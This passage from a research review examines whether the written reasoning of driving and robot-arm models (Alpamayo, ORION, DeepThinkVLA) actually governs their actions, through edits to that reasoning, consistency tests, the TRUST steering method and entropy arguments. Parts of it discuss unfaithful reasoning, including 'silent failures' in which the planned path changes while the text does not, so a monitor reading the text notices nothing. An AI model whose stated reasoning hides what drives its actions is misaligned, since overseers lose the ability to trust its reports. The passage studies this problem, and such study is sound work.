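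The two values of $d$ aren't really comparable either, so it is safer to compare the results in metres. For R1, the researchers averaged each run and then measured the variation between runs, which removes moment-to-moment variation. The values for Alpamayo 1.5 appear to include that variation, which would make them smaller than the R1 method would.

Metres also give a sense of what the effect on real footage amounts to. Rewriting Alpamayo 1.5's decision moved the end of its path by 2.1 metres beyond the paraphrase effect, in a plan that covers 6.4 seconds. If all of that came from braking, a steady deceleration of

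$$\frac{2 \times 2.1}{6.4^2} \approx 0.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

would be enough to produce it. Stopping at the crosswalk took 2.5 m/s². The average covers many kinds of decision, some of them about steering, and it could hide a few scenes where the path changed a great deal. Still, in the typical scene the sentence nudges the plan and the images largely determine it.

The simulator probably exaggerates the influence of the text. NVIDIA trained the Alpamayo models on real footage, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that unfamiliar simulated images may weaken the models' vision. They therefore treat their effect sizes as upper bounds. But Manalu and colleagues also found the effect on real footage, so the simulator doesn't fully explain it.

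Both groups found that Alpamayo 1.5 responds to meaning more consistently than R1, but they disagree about how the two models differ. Manalu and colleagues say that the only difference is reinforcement learning, while Nguyen and colleagues say that version 1.5 also has a stronger language backbone and more training data. The cause of the greater consistency will remain uncertain until someone tests versions that differ in only one respect.

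### The scene where contradictory reasoning changed nothing

*CausalDriveBench* seems to contradict these results. In its test of two driving models, one of which was Alpamayo 1.5, contradictory reasoning left the planned paths almost unchanged in normal conditions.

The test used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching, the light has turned red, accelerate, turn left, and turn right. Alpamayo 1.5 did not respond to any of them, even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion, leaving the text as the only informative input. OpenREAD, the other driving model, responded clearly to the text only when both were hidden.

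One explanation that fits the salience result is that a sentence can't outweigh evidence as strong as a green light and an open road. That would account for the paths planned with the cameras on, but not for why Alpamayo 1.5 ignored the text when it had no such evidence. A simpler possibility is that the replacement text never properly reached its decoder. The other two groups checked their insertion method by putting each model's own text back in, but the description of this test mentions no such check.

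The test may also have used an output format that Alpamayo 1.5 doesn't use when it drives. The model normally produces its path with a flow-matching decoder, but prompts elsewhere in the benchmark ask it to write the path as a list of coordinates. Either way, one scene can't outweigh 349 real driving events, and the result is best read as a reminder that the text sometimes has no effect.

The rest of *CausalDriveBench* tests whether a model can act on a scene description written by the researchers, which isn't the same as acting on its own reasoning. Each prompt describes an imagined change to the scene, such as a pedestrian stepping off the kerb, and the model has to give a new path. ORION returned almost the same path in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo 1.5 did so in 34.0%, but its path changed appropriately in only 16.8%.

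The benchmark also found almost no correlation, across 13 models, between answering causal questions correctly and planning accurate paths. It concludes that language and planning are decoupled, but a comparison between models can't show that, because a model that followed its text closely would still plan badly if the text were wrong.

### Does the text at least match the path?

Two studies used footage from the same dataset to check whether Alpamayo-R1's path matches the direction it states, and got conflicting results. Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, ran the model three times on each of 100 clips and found that "nudge" and "keep lane" matched the path every time. Manalu and colleagues found that a stated left or right matched the path in 59 of 121 scenes, about the rate expected by chance. They also found matches in 71 of 155 scenes for Alpamayo 1.5 and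 187 of 202 for AutoVLA on DriveLM.

The measure used by Manalu and colleagues is the side on which the path ends. That works for a turn at a junction but not for a nudge. Suppose a car follows its lane at 10 m/s around a gentle bend with a radius of 500 metres. In 6.4 seconds it covers 64 metres, and the bend alone carries it sideways by

$$\frac{64^2}{2 \times 500} \approx 4.1 \text{ metres}.$$

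A car might move one metre sideways to pass a parked truck. If it nudged left on a right-hand bend, it would therefore still end up about three metres to the right and count as contradicting its written reasoning. On a straight road, a car that passed the truck and returned to its line would end up with no sideways shift. If bends determined most of the endpoints, this measure would give a match rate near 50% whether or not the text was accurate.

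AutoVLA's high score may come from different manoeuvres. Its "left" and "right" paths end a median of 7.06 metres apart, which suggests that many were real turns. The model also receives a driving instruction as input, so its text and path could both be based on that instruction. The comparison between 187 of 202 and 71 of 155 is therefore weaker evidence about honesty than it appears.

A fairer test would run the model on the same scene twice, once with "nudge left" and once with "nudge right", and measure the sideways gap between the two paths. The bend would affect both paths equally and cancel out. Manalu and colleagues already have such pairs from their rewritten decisions, but they report how far the path moved, not which way.

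The perfect scores from Mayumu and colleagues are no more reliable. Their paper gives rules for judging claims about stopping, slowing down and turning, but none for claims about keeping the lane or nudging. Those last two kinds of claim may have passed because no strict rule applied to them.

A stated stop matched the planned path 62.1% of the time, and a stated deceleration matched it 69.0% of the time. To count as a stop, the planned speed must fall below 0.5 m/s by the end of the path. A car travelling at 20 m/s would have to brake at 3.1 m/s² for the path's full 6.4 seconds to meet that rule. A driver who saw a red light far ahead would brake more gently, and the rule would count that as a failure to stop. Some mismatches are surely real, but this rule overstates how common they are.

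#### Keyword matching and missing claims

Mayumu and colleagues identified actions by searching the text for keywords in ten categories. Such a search can easily make mistakes. It could count "There is no need to stop" as a decision to stop, and it would miss "resume speed" unless the list included "resume".

The paper's totals suggest that the program missed many claims. The paper lists 78 mismatches between text and path but gives 160 of the 300 outputs (53.3%) a low consistency score. At least 82 outputs therefore scored low without a listed mismatch, perhaps because the program found no action in them. Excluding those outputs would raise the average consistency from 48% to about two-thirds.

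Nguyen and colleagues avoided the keyword problem by using language models as labellers, whose labels agreed almost perfectly with a person's on 200 samples. They also allowed for vague wording by giving each phrase a set of acceptable actions. But at low speeds, their comparison is very sensitive to small changes in speed. Between 2 and 4 m/s, both Alpamayo models' target speeds were within 10% of their current speeds in all but one of 4,542 cases. If the written plan was to slow down, a tiny decrease counted as agreement and a tiny increase as disagreement.

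The Alpamayo models also tended to brake early and then creep forward while the instruction in their text was still to stop. This lowered their agreement scores at close range, although the car had already mostly carried out the instruction. It helps explain why Alpamayo 1.5 can score lower on agreement than ORION even though it follows its text more.

### Is the text true?

The accuracy of a model's text matters a great deal if the model follows it. Mayumu and colleagues compared what Alpamayo-R1 wrote with automatic labels of the objects around the car. They found that 8.9% of the outputs they could check mentioned objects that weren't there. Their headline figure, an overall fidelity of 42.5%, is much worse. It averages a score for objects and a score for actions.

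The object score, 35.3%, is lowered by leaving out relevant objects as well as by naming wrong ones. It is the number of correctly named objects divided by the number that were either named or relevant. If the model correctly names the truck in its way but leaves out two other relevant road users, it scores one-third. A one-sentence explanation of a decision will usually lose points this way because it leaves something out.

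The same problem affects the 94 outputs in which the model failed to mention a pedestrian. The rule counts anyone up to 30 metres ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 metres to either side, so an unmentioned person on the pavement behind the car would count as missed. Some of the 94 outputs may have left out someone the car needed to avoid, but the total doesn't show how many.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of their area. Both the text and the path changed in 221 of 265 cases, which they classify as faithful. In 38 cases the path changed but the text did not. They call these silent failures, since a monitor reading the text would notice nothing. But the test lacks a control. Changing only the random seed, with the images untouched, produced different text in 88 of the 100 clips. The same randomness could explain much of the change after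 blurring and some of the silent failures.

The object-removal test by Manalu and colleagues gives better evidence that the text reflects what is in the scene. When a model cited an object in its reasoning, they erased that object from the camera images and ran the model again. For AutoVLA and both Alpamayo models, the new text never described the object as still present. But the planned path didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo 1.5 changed its sentence from nudging right around a truck to nudging left for another vehicle, yet planned almost the same path as before. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

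In the simulator, ORION's text was much less accurate than the Alpamayo models' text. When a pedestrian stood or walked in its lane, ORION's text mentioned something that wasn't there in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION's text gave the right colour in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light. These errors may not affect ORION's driving much, because the meaning of the text has so little effect on its planner.

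Written reasoning affects driving more in Alpamayo 1.5. On an empty suburban road, the model kept writing about speed bumps and animals that did not exist, and the car got stuck in all four trials. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced those sentences with a statement that the road was clear, the car finished the route every time.

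## Does correcting a robot's reasoning correct its behaviour?

Researchers have corrected the written reasoning of two robot arms and a driving model, then measured how each behaved. One arm succeeded far more often with the corrected text. The other completed no more tasks than before, although its reasoning became much more accurate. The driving model stayed somewhat closer to the path a human driver took.

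### Embodied chain-of-thought

The arm that benefited most is also the oldest of the three. In 2024, Zawalski and colleagues trained it to write a fixed series of items before moving: a restatement of the task, a plan, the current subtask, a short movement phrase such as "move left", the gripper's pixel position, and a labelled box around each object. They called this method embodied chain-of-thought.

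Other models produced most of the training text. For about 60,000 recorded demonstrations, a vision-language model described the scene, a detector located the objects, and Google's Gemini 1.0 wrote the plan and subtasks. The movement phrase came from the recording itself, with software picking whichever of 729 phrases matched the arm's movement over the next four time steps. In training, the phrase therefore described what the arm was about to do, which made it useful for predicting the action.

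With a familiar camera view, the arm succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 44% for the same base model trained on the same demonstrations without reasoning. With an unfamiliar view, the figures were 64% and 30%. A version that reasoned only about plans and subtasks succeeded in 48% of trials with either view, so reasoning about objects and movement contributed much of the gain. Practice at writing reasoning may also account for some of it. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) found that such practice can improve a robot even if it later acts without writing any reasoning.

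The trials with corrected reasoning, described earlier, used the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup or picking up an object that isn't yellow. The arm succeeded 32% of the time by itself. It succeeded 80% of the time when a person made one remark per trial and ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning in response, with the new reasoning held fixed for five steps. Zawalski and colleagues also gave corrections to two models that don't write reasoning, by having ChatGPT work the remark into the instruction. Those models benefited less, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the gain.

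But the person could see the scene and chose when to step in. Some remarks, such as "release the mushroom now!", were close to direct commands, which an arm could follow without responding to a corrected description of the scene. The experiment also tried only helpful corrections. Wrong ones would have shown whether the arm followed the text when it conflicted with the images.

### Which parts of the text DeepThinkVLA relies on

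In *DeepThinkVLA*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) built a robot-arm model that writes a short paragraph and then outputs ten steps of movement at once. Its training text describes where the relevant objects are and what to do next, such as picking up a bowl, but not which direction to move. The researchers trained the model by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, with a reward for completing the task and a small one for the right text format. Neither reward depended on whether the text was true.

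They tested the model on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, and replaced its reasoning with blank placeholders. They then repeated the test with limits on the arm's joints, so that it had to reach the same goals by different movements. These are the success rates:

| Training | Normal, with text | Normal, text blanked | Joint limits, with text | Joint limits, text blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
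| Imitation only | 96.8% | 96.4% | 64.8% | 60.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 97.0% | 96.5% | 72.6% | 68.8% |

Reinforcement learning made Yin and colleagues' robot arm more robust to joint limits, but not visibly more dependent on its written reasoning. They argue that imitation alone produces "fake reasoning" with no influence on the action, and that the reinforcement learning used to train their final model creates the link. Their main evidence is that joint limits hurt the imitation-only model about as much as a model that doesn't reason at all, and hurt the final model less. But in the table, blanking the text under joint limits lowered the imitation-only model's score by 4.3 points and the final model's by 3.8.

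Random text reduced success more than blank text did, lowering the average to 85.1%. Yin and colleagues suggest that the model uses its text when there is some and falls back on the images when there isn't. Most of the loss came from one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, where success fell to 60.2%. All ten tasks in that group take place in the same scene, so only the language specifies whether the arm should turn on the stove or move the wine bottle. In the other groups, the scene or the type of task determines more of what the arm has to do.

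Trinh and colleagues used this property to find out what the action decoder takes from the text. They corrupted DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in several ways, including shuffling its sentences, reversing its direction words and inserting random tokens. Renaming the objects did the most harm, especially on LIBERO-Goal. In one trial the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the researchers changed the reasoning to turning the knob on the cream cheese, and the arm moved towards the cream cheese. In the few trials the researchers examined closely, the arm still completed the task when the altered text named something that wasn't in the scene.

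They also tested the opposite case, in which the reasoning was right and the instruction was wrong. When they renamed the objects in the instruction and let the model reason from it, the arm usually failed. When they kept the wrong instruction but supplied the reasoning the model would have written from the correct instruction, the success rate partly recovered on every task, but by less than they had predicted.

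So DeepThinkVLA's text can redirect the arm, correctly or incorrectly. But by design, the right goal appeared only in the reasoning. In normal use the instruction also contains it, so correcting the reasoning can add much less. The test also lacked a condition with a wrong instruction and no reasoning, so some of the recovery may have come from removing misleading text rather than supplying correct text.

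### Correctable and actionable

A person can't rewrite a robot's reasoning several times a minute, so the next step was to automate the correction. *When Reasoning Helps Action*, from a group at Stanford, presents a system called TRUST that does this while the model is still writing. The paper calls reasoning correctable if something can detect that it is going wrong and improve it as the model writes, and actionable if improving it changes the robot's behaviour in the intended direction.

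In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning was both correctable and actionable. Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model from the previous section, approached a left turn and wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green, but the left-turn arrow was yellow. When the researchers substituted text about the arrow and the need to stop, the car slowed down, and the ADE of the closest of its six sampled paths fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02. If the car had kept accelerating, the reasoning would have been correctable but not actionable.

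Actionability is a weaker requirement than faithfulness as Foutter and colleagues define it. The decoder can take most of its information from the cameras, as long as correcting the text still has the effect it should.

### How TRUST corrects a sentence

TRUST relies on a value model, a second vision-language model that sees the same images and the text written so far. It estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct:

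$$V(o, z_{<t}) = \Pr(\text{the finished text is correct} \mid o,\, z_{<t}).$$

To train the value model, the researchers had the driving model write six pieces of reasoning for each scene and kept the scenes where these contradicted each other. A vision-language model then labelled a piece correct only if its claims about the scene were true and the action it proposed was appropriate. The value model for driving learned from about 49,000 labelled pieces, and a separate one for the robot arm learned from about 47,000.

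While the driving model or robot writes, TRUST checks whether $V$ has fallen below a threshold. If it has, TRUST takes the ten most likely next tokens and changes their probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{TRUST}}(w) \;\propto\; \pi(w)\, e^{\beta\, g(w)}.$$

Here $\pi(w)$ is the original probability of token $w$, and $g(w)$ is the value model's estimate of the log-odds that the text will end up correct if $w$ comes next. The formula has the same form as the one for combining a language model's advice with estimated rewards, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. The driving model and robot stay unchanged. Other methods instead keep the written plan fixed and choose an action that matches it.

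In driving, $\beta$ is 15, which makes the correction strong. Suppose that at the crosswalk the model gives "keep" a probability of 0.9 and "slow" 0.1, and the value model estimates a 40% chance of correct text after "keep" and 45% after "slow". The log-odds of these estimates differ by about 0.205, so the odds of "slow" over "keep" rise by a factor of $e^{15 \times 0.205} \approx 22$, and the probability of "slow" rises to 0.71. A five-point difference in the estimates is therefore enough to overturn a nine-to-one preference for "keep". If the value model is wrong about such small differences, TRUST will push the text strongly in the wrong direction. The researchers also warn that strong steering could produce text unlike anything the value model saw in training.

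### Driving: better text and somewhat better paths

On 730 pieces of reasoning from new scenes, TRUST raised the share that the judge marked correct from 75.9% to 90.0%. It fixed 76.1% of the wrong pieces and made 5.6% of the right ones wrong. The comparison method, Best-of-4, has the driving model write four complete pieces and keeps the one that the value model rates highest. It takes about as long as TRUST and reached 85.9%. Best-of-4 made fewer right pieces wrong, but it fixed only 46.0% of the wrong ones, because it can't help when all four attempts are wrong.

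These scores depend on the judge, Claude Opus 5. Under a stricter judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, scores on 100 of the scenes rose slightly less, from 67.8% to 79.5%. Agreement between the two judges makes it less likely that TRUST merely learned to produce text that one judge favours. But the judge sees images from a single moment and is instructed not to accept claims about motion unless the picture makes them unmistakable. Claims it can't confirm or refute are left out of the score. This would often exclude claims that a driver needs to get right, such as "The van is merging into our lane".

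The researchers then let the model drive in 888 simulated clips reconstructed from real roads. With TRUST, the car's greatest distance from the human driver's path fell by 5.9% on average, a statistically significant change. Collisions fell from 16.22% of clips to 15.32%, but this change was not statistically significant.

The paper's larger safety result comes from 300 hard clips, where the collision rate fell from 15.33% to 10.67%. The researchers defined a clip as hard if, without steering, the car had strayed more than 30 metres from the human's path. This exposes the result to regression to the mean, because some of those drives went badly by chance and would have gone better on a second attempt even without correction.

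Best-of-4 helps to check for this, because it faced the same clips. Subtracting the hard clips from the full set gives the results for the other 588:

| | No steering | Best-of-4 | TRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the human's path, hard clips | 67.3 m | 61.7 m | 59.6 m |
| Greatest distance, other clips | 8.0 m | 9.3 m | 9.5 m |
| Collisions, 300 hard clips | 46 | 46 | 32 |
| Collisions, 588 other clips | 98 | 99 | 104 |

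The changes in distance look like regression to the mean, because under both methods the distances shrank on the hard clips and grew on the others. TRUST's 11.5% improvement on the hard clips is therefore probably inflated, and the 5.9% improvement across all clips is a fairer figure. This particular bias does not affect TRUST's advantage of about 2 metres over Best-of-4 on the hard clips.

Regression to the mean, however, is an unlikely explanation for the drop from 46 to 32 collisions on the hard clips, because those clips initially had no more collisions than the rest and Best-of-4 left the number at 46. Chance is harder to dismiss, because TRUST had six more collisions than the unsteered model on the other clips, and near misses on the hard clips rose from 15 to 18. The researchers tested the drop in collisions against the unsteered model but not against Best-of-4. Running the unsteered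 model a second time on the same clips would show how much the results vary without any correction.

There is better evidence that the car acted on the new text. On the hard clips, the number of statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, while the total loss of speed in the one second after such statements rose by a larger factor, from 8.4 to 24.0 m/s. The measure slightly overstates the slowing because it compares the starting speed with the lowest of three later readings, but it does so for both versions.

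The benefit may have a simpler explanation. TRUST made the text more cautious, and the unsteered car drove 2.57 m/s faster than the human on average. With TRUST, the excess was 2.27 m/s. Text that recommended slowing down in every scene might have achieved some of this improvement without being more accurate, but the experiment did not include such text as a control.

TRUST also adds about 81% to the time the model needs for each step, bringing it to roughly 2.3 seconds on a high-end processor. In that time, a car travelling at 10 m/s covers 23 metres, which is more than the 20 metres to the crosswalk. Without TRUST, it would cover about 13 metres per step.

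### The robot arm: better text and the same success

The Stanford group applied the same method to DeepThinkVLA, on a harder version of LIBERO with distracting objects and changed textures and lighting. This time the judge scored four kinds of claim separately. Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for claims about whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8% to 85.9% for claims about what to do next. It barely changed for claims about positions and the identity of objects.

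Task success was about the same without TRUST (78.9%) as with it (78.3%) over 1,509 trials. Steering changed the outcome of 145 trials, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. So the text had some effect on the arm, but improving the text didn't make the arm succeed more often.

One possible reason is that TRUST improved the parts of the text that matter least to the decoder. Trinh and colleagues found that the arm depends most on the names of objects, and those were already right 94.4% of the time. The cameras can directly show whether the gripper is empty.

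To test the link more directly, the researchers replaced the reasoning in 100 trials and compared the results:

| Text given to the decoder | Task success | Change from the original (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 86% | |
| Ground truth | 89% | +3 points (−2 to 8) |
| Object names changed | 87% | +1 (−5 to 7) |
| Proposed action reversed | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) |
| Gibberish | 90% | +4 (−1 to 9) |
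| No text | 91% | +5 (0 to 10) |

Every interval includes zero, so the table doesn't show that removing the text helps, or even that correct text is useless. The data are consistent with a benefit of up to 8 points from correct text, but they make a larger one unlikely. Nothing suggests that the arm carried out the reversed actions.

The gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited steps, but in no consistent direction. Swapping "grasp" and "release" changed fewer commands than gibberish did. None of the edits changed the gripper's closest distance to its target by more than 1.3 millimetres on average.

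The results for gibberish and renamed objects seem to conflict with the earlier studies, where random text and wrong names were clearly harmful. The mix of tasks may explain the difference, because that harm was concentrated in LIBERO-Goal, and a sample of 100 trials with few LIBERO-Goal tasks could easily miss it.

#### Does the gripper do what the text says?

The researchers also compared the written reasoning with how the robot's fingers moved. About 81% of the reasoning included an intention to grasp or release something. Over the next ten steps, the fingers moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, the opposite way in 14.9%, and less than 2 millimetres in 76.1%.

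The 9% figure may understate how often the arm follows the text. "Pick up the cream cheese" is a reasonable thing to write while the arm is still on its way there, and the fingers shouldn't close until it arrives. Movements opposite to the text are stronger evidence that the arm isn't following it. When the text called for a release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened. But even that can be right. If the text wrongly describes the gripper as holding a pot and calls for putting it down, closing the fingers around the pot is better than following the text.

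This also suggests that TRUST may have made the text a more accurate description of what the arm was going to do anyway, rather than making the arm follow the text. With steering, the fingers moved as stated in 14.0% of cases and the opposite way in 10.4%, but they moved about as often as before, and task success didn't change.

#### Why one arm took corrections and the other didn't

Differences in the training text may partly explain why corrections worked so much better in 2024. Zawalski and colleagues trained their arm on phrases such as "move left" that matched the recorded motion. DeepThinkVLA learned from descriptions of the next goal, so its decoder has to infer the movement from the images.

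*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) compared these kinds of text within a single model. Adding movement descriptions raised success on a difficult benchmark from 19.0% to 23.1%, while adding only goals, plans, subtasks or explanations lowered it slightly. It did not test whether the arm followed corrections to the text. In the correction experiments, a person who could see the answer helped the first arm and an automatic system helped the second, which may also explain the different results. Training one arm on both kinds of text and giving it the same corrections each time would separate the effect of the text from the effect of the helper.

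## What would it mean for reasoning to reduce a policy's uncertainty?

A policy that writes before it acts usually becomes more certain of its action as it writes. Its certainty provably can't fall on average over the texts it might write. This holds whether the texts are true or false, so growing certainty is weak evidence that the reasoning has helped.

### Entropy before and after the text

For a policy that has received an observation $o$ and written nothing yet, the entropy of its action probabilities is

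$$H(A \mid o) = -\sum_a p(a \mid o)\,\log_2 p(a \mid o),$$

where $A$ is the policy's still undecided action. The unit is the bit. Entropy is 0 when the policy is sure to take one action, and 1 bit when it is equally likely to brake or drive on. Averaging over observations gives the conditional entropy $H(A \mid O)$. Averaging over observations and the texts that the policy writes about them gives $H(A \mid O, Z)$, the uncertainty that remains once the text exists. The difference is the conditional mutual information,

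$$I(A; Z \mid O) = H(A \mid O) - H(A \mid O, Z).$$

*Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) describes this quantity as the value of knowing one thing for predicting another when you already know a third.

Before the text exists, the probability of an action is an average over all the texts that the policy might write:

$$p(a \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, p(a \mid o, z).$$

Putting this average into $H(A \mid o)$ and subtracting the mean entropy after each text leaves

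$$H(A \mid o) - \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, H(A \mid o, z) = \sum_z p(z \mid o) \sum_a p(a \mid o, z)\, \log_2 \frac{p(a \mid o, z)}{p(a \mid o)}.$$

The inner sum is a KL divergence, which is zero if the text leaves the action probabilities unchanged and positive otherwise. So $H(A \mid O, Z) \le H(A \mid O)$.

The fall in entropy therefore measures how strongly a policy's own texts steer it. It is zero for Policy A, which brakes with probability 0.9 whatever it writes. The measure does not depend on whether the action is right or the text is true, and it includes effects of wording alone, like those in ORION, as well as effects of meaning.

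A single text can still leave the policy less certain. Suppose 80% of a policy's texts make it brake with probability 0.99, and the other 20% say that the pedestrian's intention is unclear and make it brake with probability 0.5. Before any text, the policy's entropy is 0.49 bits. It falls to 0.08 bits after a text of the first kind and rises to 1 bit after one of the second. The average entropy after a text is 0.26 bits.

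### Why a more certain policy can be a worse one

A policy could ignore its cameras, toss a coin to decide whether to write "brake" or "drive on", and then do what it wrote. Writing the text would reduce the entropy of its action from 1 bit to 0, the largest reduction possible with two actions, but wouldn't help it choose the right action.

Reinforcement learning can produce language-model agents whose reasoning varies from one attempt to the next but hardly depends on the input. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) calls this template collapse. Developers often monitor training by the entropy of the reasoning text, which stays high in a collapsed agent. In the paper's experiments, that entropy had a slightly negative rank correlation with final performance (−0.11 to −0.14), while the correlation for a measure of how much the text depended on the input reached +0.39.

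The crosswalk gives a less extreme case than the coin. Suppose half of a policy's texts lead it to brake with probability 0.95 and the other half with probability 0.25. Its average probability of braking is 0.6. Log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right action, shows what happens to correctness:

| | Acting on the average over texts | Acting on one text (mean) |
|---|---|---|
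| Entropy | 0.97 bits | 0.55 bits |
| Log loss if braking is right | 0.74 bits | 1.04 bits |
| Log loss if driving on is right | 1.32 bits | 2.37 bits |

The text makes the policy more certain but worsens its log loss, whichever action is right. If the policy samples actions according to their probabilities, the car brakes in 60% of runs whether the policy acts on the average over texts or on a single text. If the policy always takes the more probable action, the car brakes every time when the policy acts on the average, but only half the time when it acts on a single text.

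No choice of numbers can reverse the result for log loss. The logarithm curves downwards, so by Jensen's inequality the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. With $a^\star$ for the right action,

$$-\log_2 \sum_z p(z \mid o)\, p(a^\star \mid o, z) \;\le\; -\sum_z p(z \mid o)\, \log_2 p(a^\star \mid o, z).$$

The left side is the log loss of the policy's average over texts, and the right side is its mean log loss after writing one text. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this inequality in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* to train language models on problems without checkable answers. They note that the two sides are equal if every text gives the right answer the same probability. For a car, this would mean that the text had no effect on the chance of the right action.

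Averaging the probabilities from several texts also narrows the gap. In the crosswalk example, averaging two texts before acting lowers the expected log loss from 1.04 to 0.89 bits, and averaging more brings it towards 0.74. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) proves the same inequality for any group of models combined by averaging.

Both inequalities use the reasoning policy's own average as the baseline, and reasoning may already have improved that average, so they don't show that reasoning makes policies worse. A designer deciding whether to add reasoning needs to compare the reasoning policy with a separate policy that never reasons, which neither inequality does. If the separate policy brakes with probability 0.3 when braking is right, its log loss is 1.74 bits and the reasoning policy does better. If it brakes with probability 0.97, its log loss is 0.04 bits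 and its entropy is 0.19 bits, so it is both more certain and more often right than the reasoning policy.

*LeAct* (2026) trains a language model on the actions of an expert, such as a planner or a game solver, with no reasoning attached. The model learns to give those actions a higher probability, averaged over the texts it might write. This objective rewards reasoning for making the expert's action more likely overall, which reasoning can fail to do even when it lowers entropy.

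### What text can add about the right action

So far $A$ has been the action that the policy takes. Let $A^\star$ be the right one, which may depend on things the car can't see, such as whether the pedestrian means to cross. If the policy writes its text from the observation and its own random choices alone, then once $o$ is given, $A^\star$ has no further influence on the text, and $p(z \mid o, a^\star) = p(z \mid o)$. Bayes' rule then gives

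$$p(a^\star \mid o, z) = \frac{p(a^\star \mid o)\; p(z \mid o, a^\star)}{p(z \mid o)} = p(a^\star \mid o).$$

So $I(A^\star; Z \mid O) = 0$, which means the text adds no information about what the car should do beyond what the observation already contains, even though it can provide a lot of information about what the car will do.

Xu and Yu (2026), in *Probe Before You Preach*, prove this for a language model that diagnoses pupils' mistakes in algebra. A pupil who answers −4 to $(-2)^2$ may have read it as $-(2^2)$, or may have multiplied −2 by 2. The model can reason about that answer for pages without learning which mistake the pupil made. Asking the pupil for $(-3)^2$ would help, because the first mistake gives −9 and the second gives −6. Similarly, written reasoning in a car can't reveal whether a pedestrian means to cross, but watching for another second may. Xu and Yu add that the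 result doesn't make overconfidence inevitable, since a model could reason at length and stay as unsure as the evidence warrants.

#### Usable information

The proof assumes a reader that can extract all the information in the observation. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an intercepted coded message. In Shannon's theory, the coded message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the decoded one, because unlimited computation could break the code. Someone who can't break the code learns almost nothing from the message, so decoding it helps them a great deal.

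They therefore define entropy relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that a limited reader could use. Applied to a control policy, the definition is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A^\star \mid O) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}}\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f(A^\star \mid O)\big],$$

the lowest average log loss that any predictor in the family can reach. The usable information that the text adds is then

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(A^\star \mid O) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(A^\star \mid O, Z).$$

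If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is zero for text written from the observation alone, but it can be large for a small action decoder. For example, the camera images and the speedometer already determine that stopping 20 metres ahead from 10 m/s takes 2.5 m/s² of braking, but a decoder that is bad at arithmetic may do better if the text includes that number. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the general point that a feature computed from the data creates no new information but can make existing information more usable. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites AlphaZero, a program that became superhuman using the rules of its games and self-play, without human examples.

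The definition also specifies the right experiment, which is to compare the best predictor without the text to the best predictor with it, scoring both on how well they predict the right action. *REV* (2022) used a measure of this type to grade written explanations by what they added compared with an empty one. On average, the text's measured value can't be negative, because the best predictor can ignore a useless text. An already trained decoder may not ignore it, though, and bad text can make individual predictions worse. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that the value for a single example is negative when a model would do better by ignoring its input.

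*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports a file-handling experiment in which written reasoning both helped and misled language-model agents. The agents received pairs of histories that differed in whether a file was locked. The history always contained that fact, so reasoning couldn't add it. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's most probable command moved the unlocked file in 18 of 114 pairs and the locked one in 4. With reasoning, it moved the unlocked file in 45 pairs and never the locked one. When the history showed a locked file but the reasoning came from the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 pairs. Reasoning helped the agent use a fact already in its history, but the agent also followed reasoning that was wrong about that fact.

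#### Knowledge and inputs that the policy lacks

Text can also help because the language model has knowledge or inputs that the policy lacks. A policy trained from scratch on one simulated town may never have seen a ball roll into the road, while a language model has learned from its training text that a child often follows. The proof above assumes an unlimited reader that already has this knowledge. But if the language model receives a road-works notice or a passenger's request that never reaches the policy, its text no longer comes from the policy's observation alone, and $I(A^\star; Z \mid O)$ can be greater than zero.

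These cases matter most for a separate reinforcement-learning policy that receives hints. In a VLA, the text and the action come from the same images, so most of the possible gain has to come from making the information in those images usable.

### Searching the web and visiting pages

*DualSpec* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the entropy inequality to explain when a research agent benefits from reasoning. The agent is a language model that answers questions by searching the web and reading pages. It writes a query for each search, and for each visit it picks a page from the results and states what to look for there. Zhong and colleagues scored each action by the mean log-probability of its tokens, with and without reasoning. Reasoning raised the score for both searches and visits, but much more for searches.

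The inequality doesn't predict their result, though they present the result as an example of it. The inequality applies to an agent's average over its own texts, but their comparison agent skipped the reasoning. They also scored whichever action the agent took, good or bad. An agent that ends its reasoning by drafting a query will give a high probability to repeating that query, even if it is useless.

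Averaging over tokens may also exaggerate the difference between the actions. Choosing among four equally likely pages involves 2 bits of uncertainty, but averaged over a 20-token web address, that is only 0.1 bits per token. A visit could therefore look almost certain even though each page had only a 25% chance of being chosen.

The accuracy results are better evidence. On GAIA, a set of research questions of which they used 103, they removed the reasoning before one kind of action at a time:

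| Questions answered correctly, of 103 | MiroThinker | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before every action | 65 | 30 |
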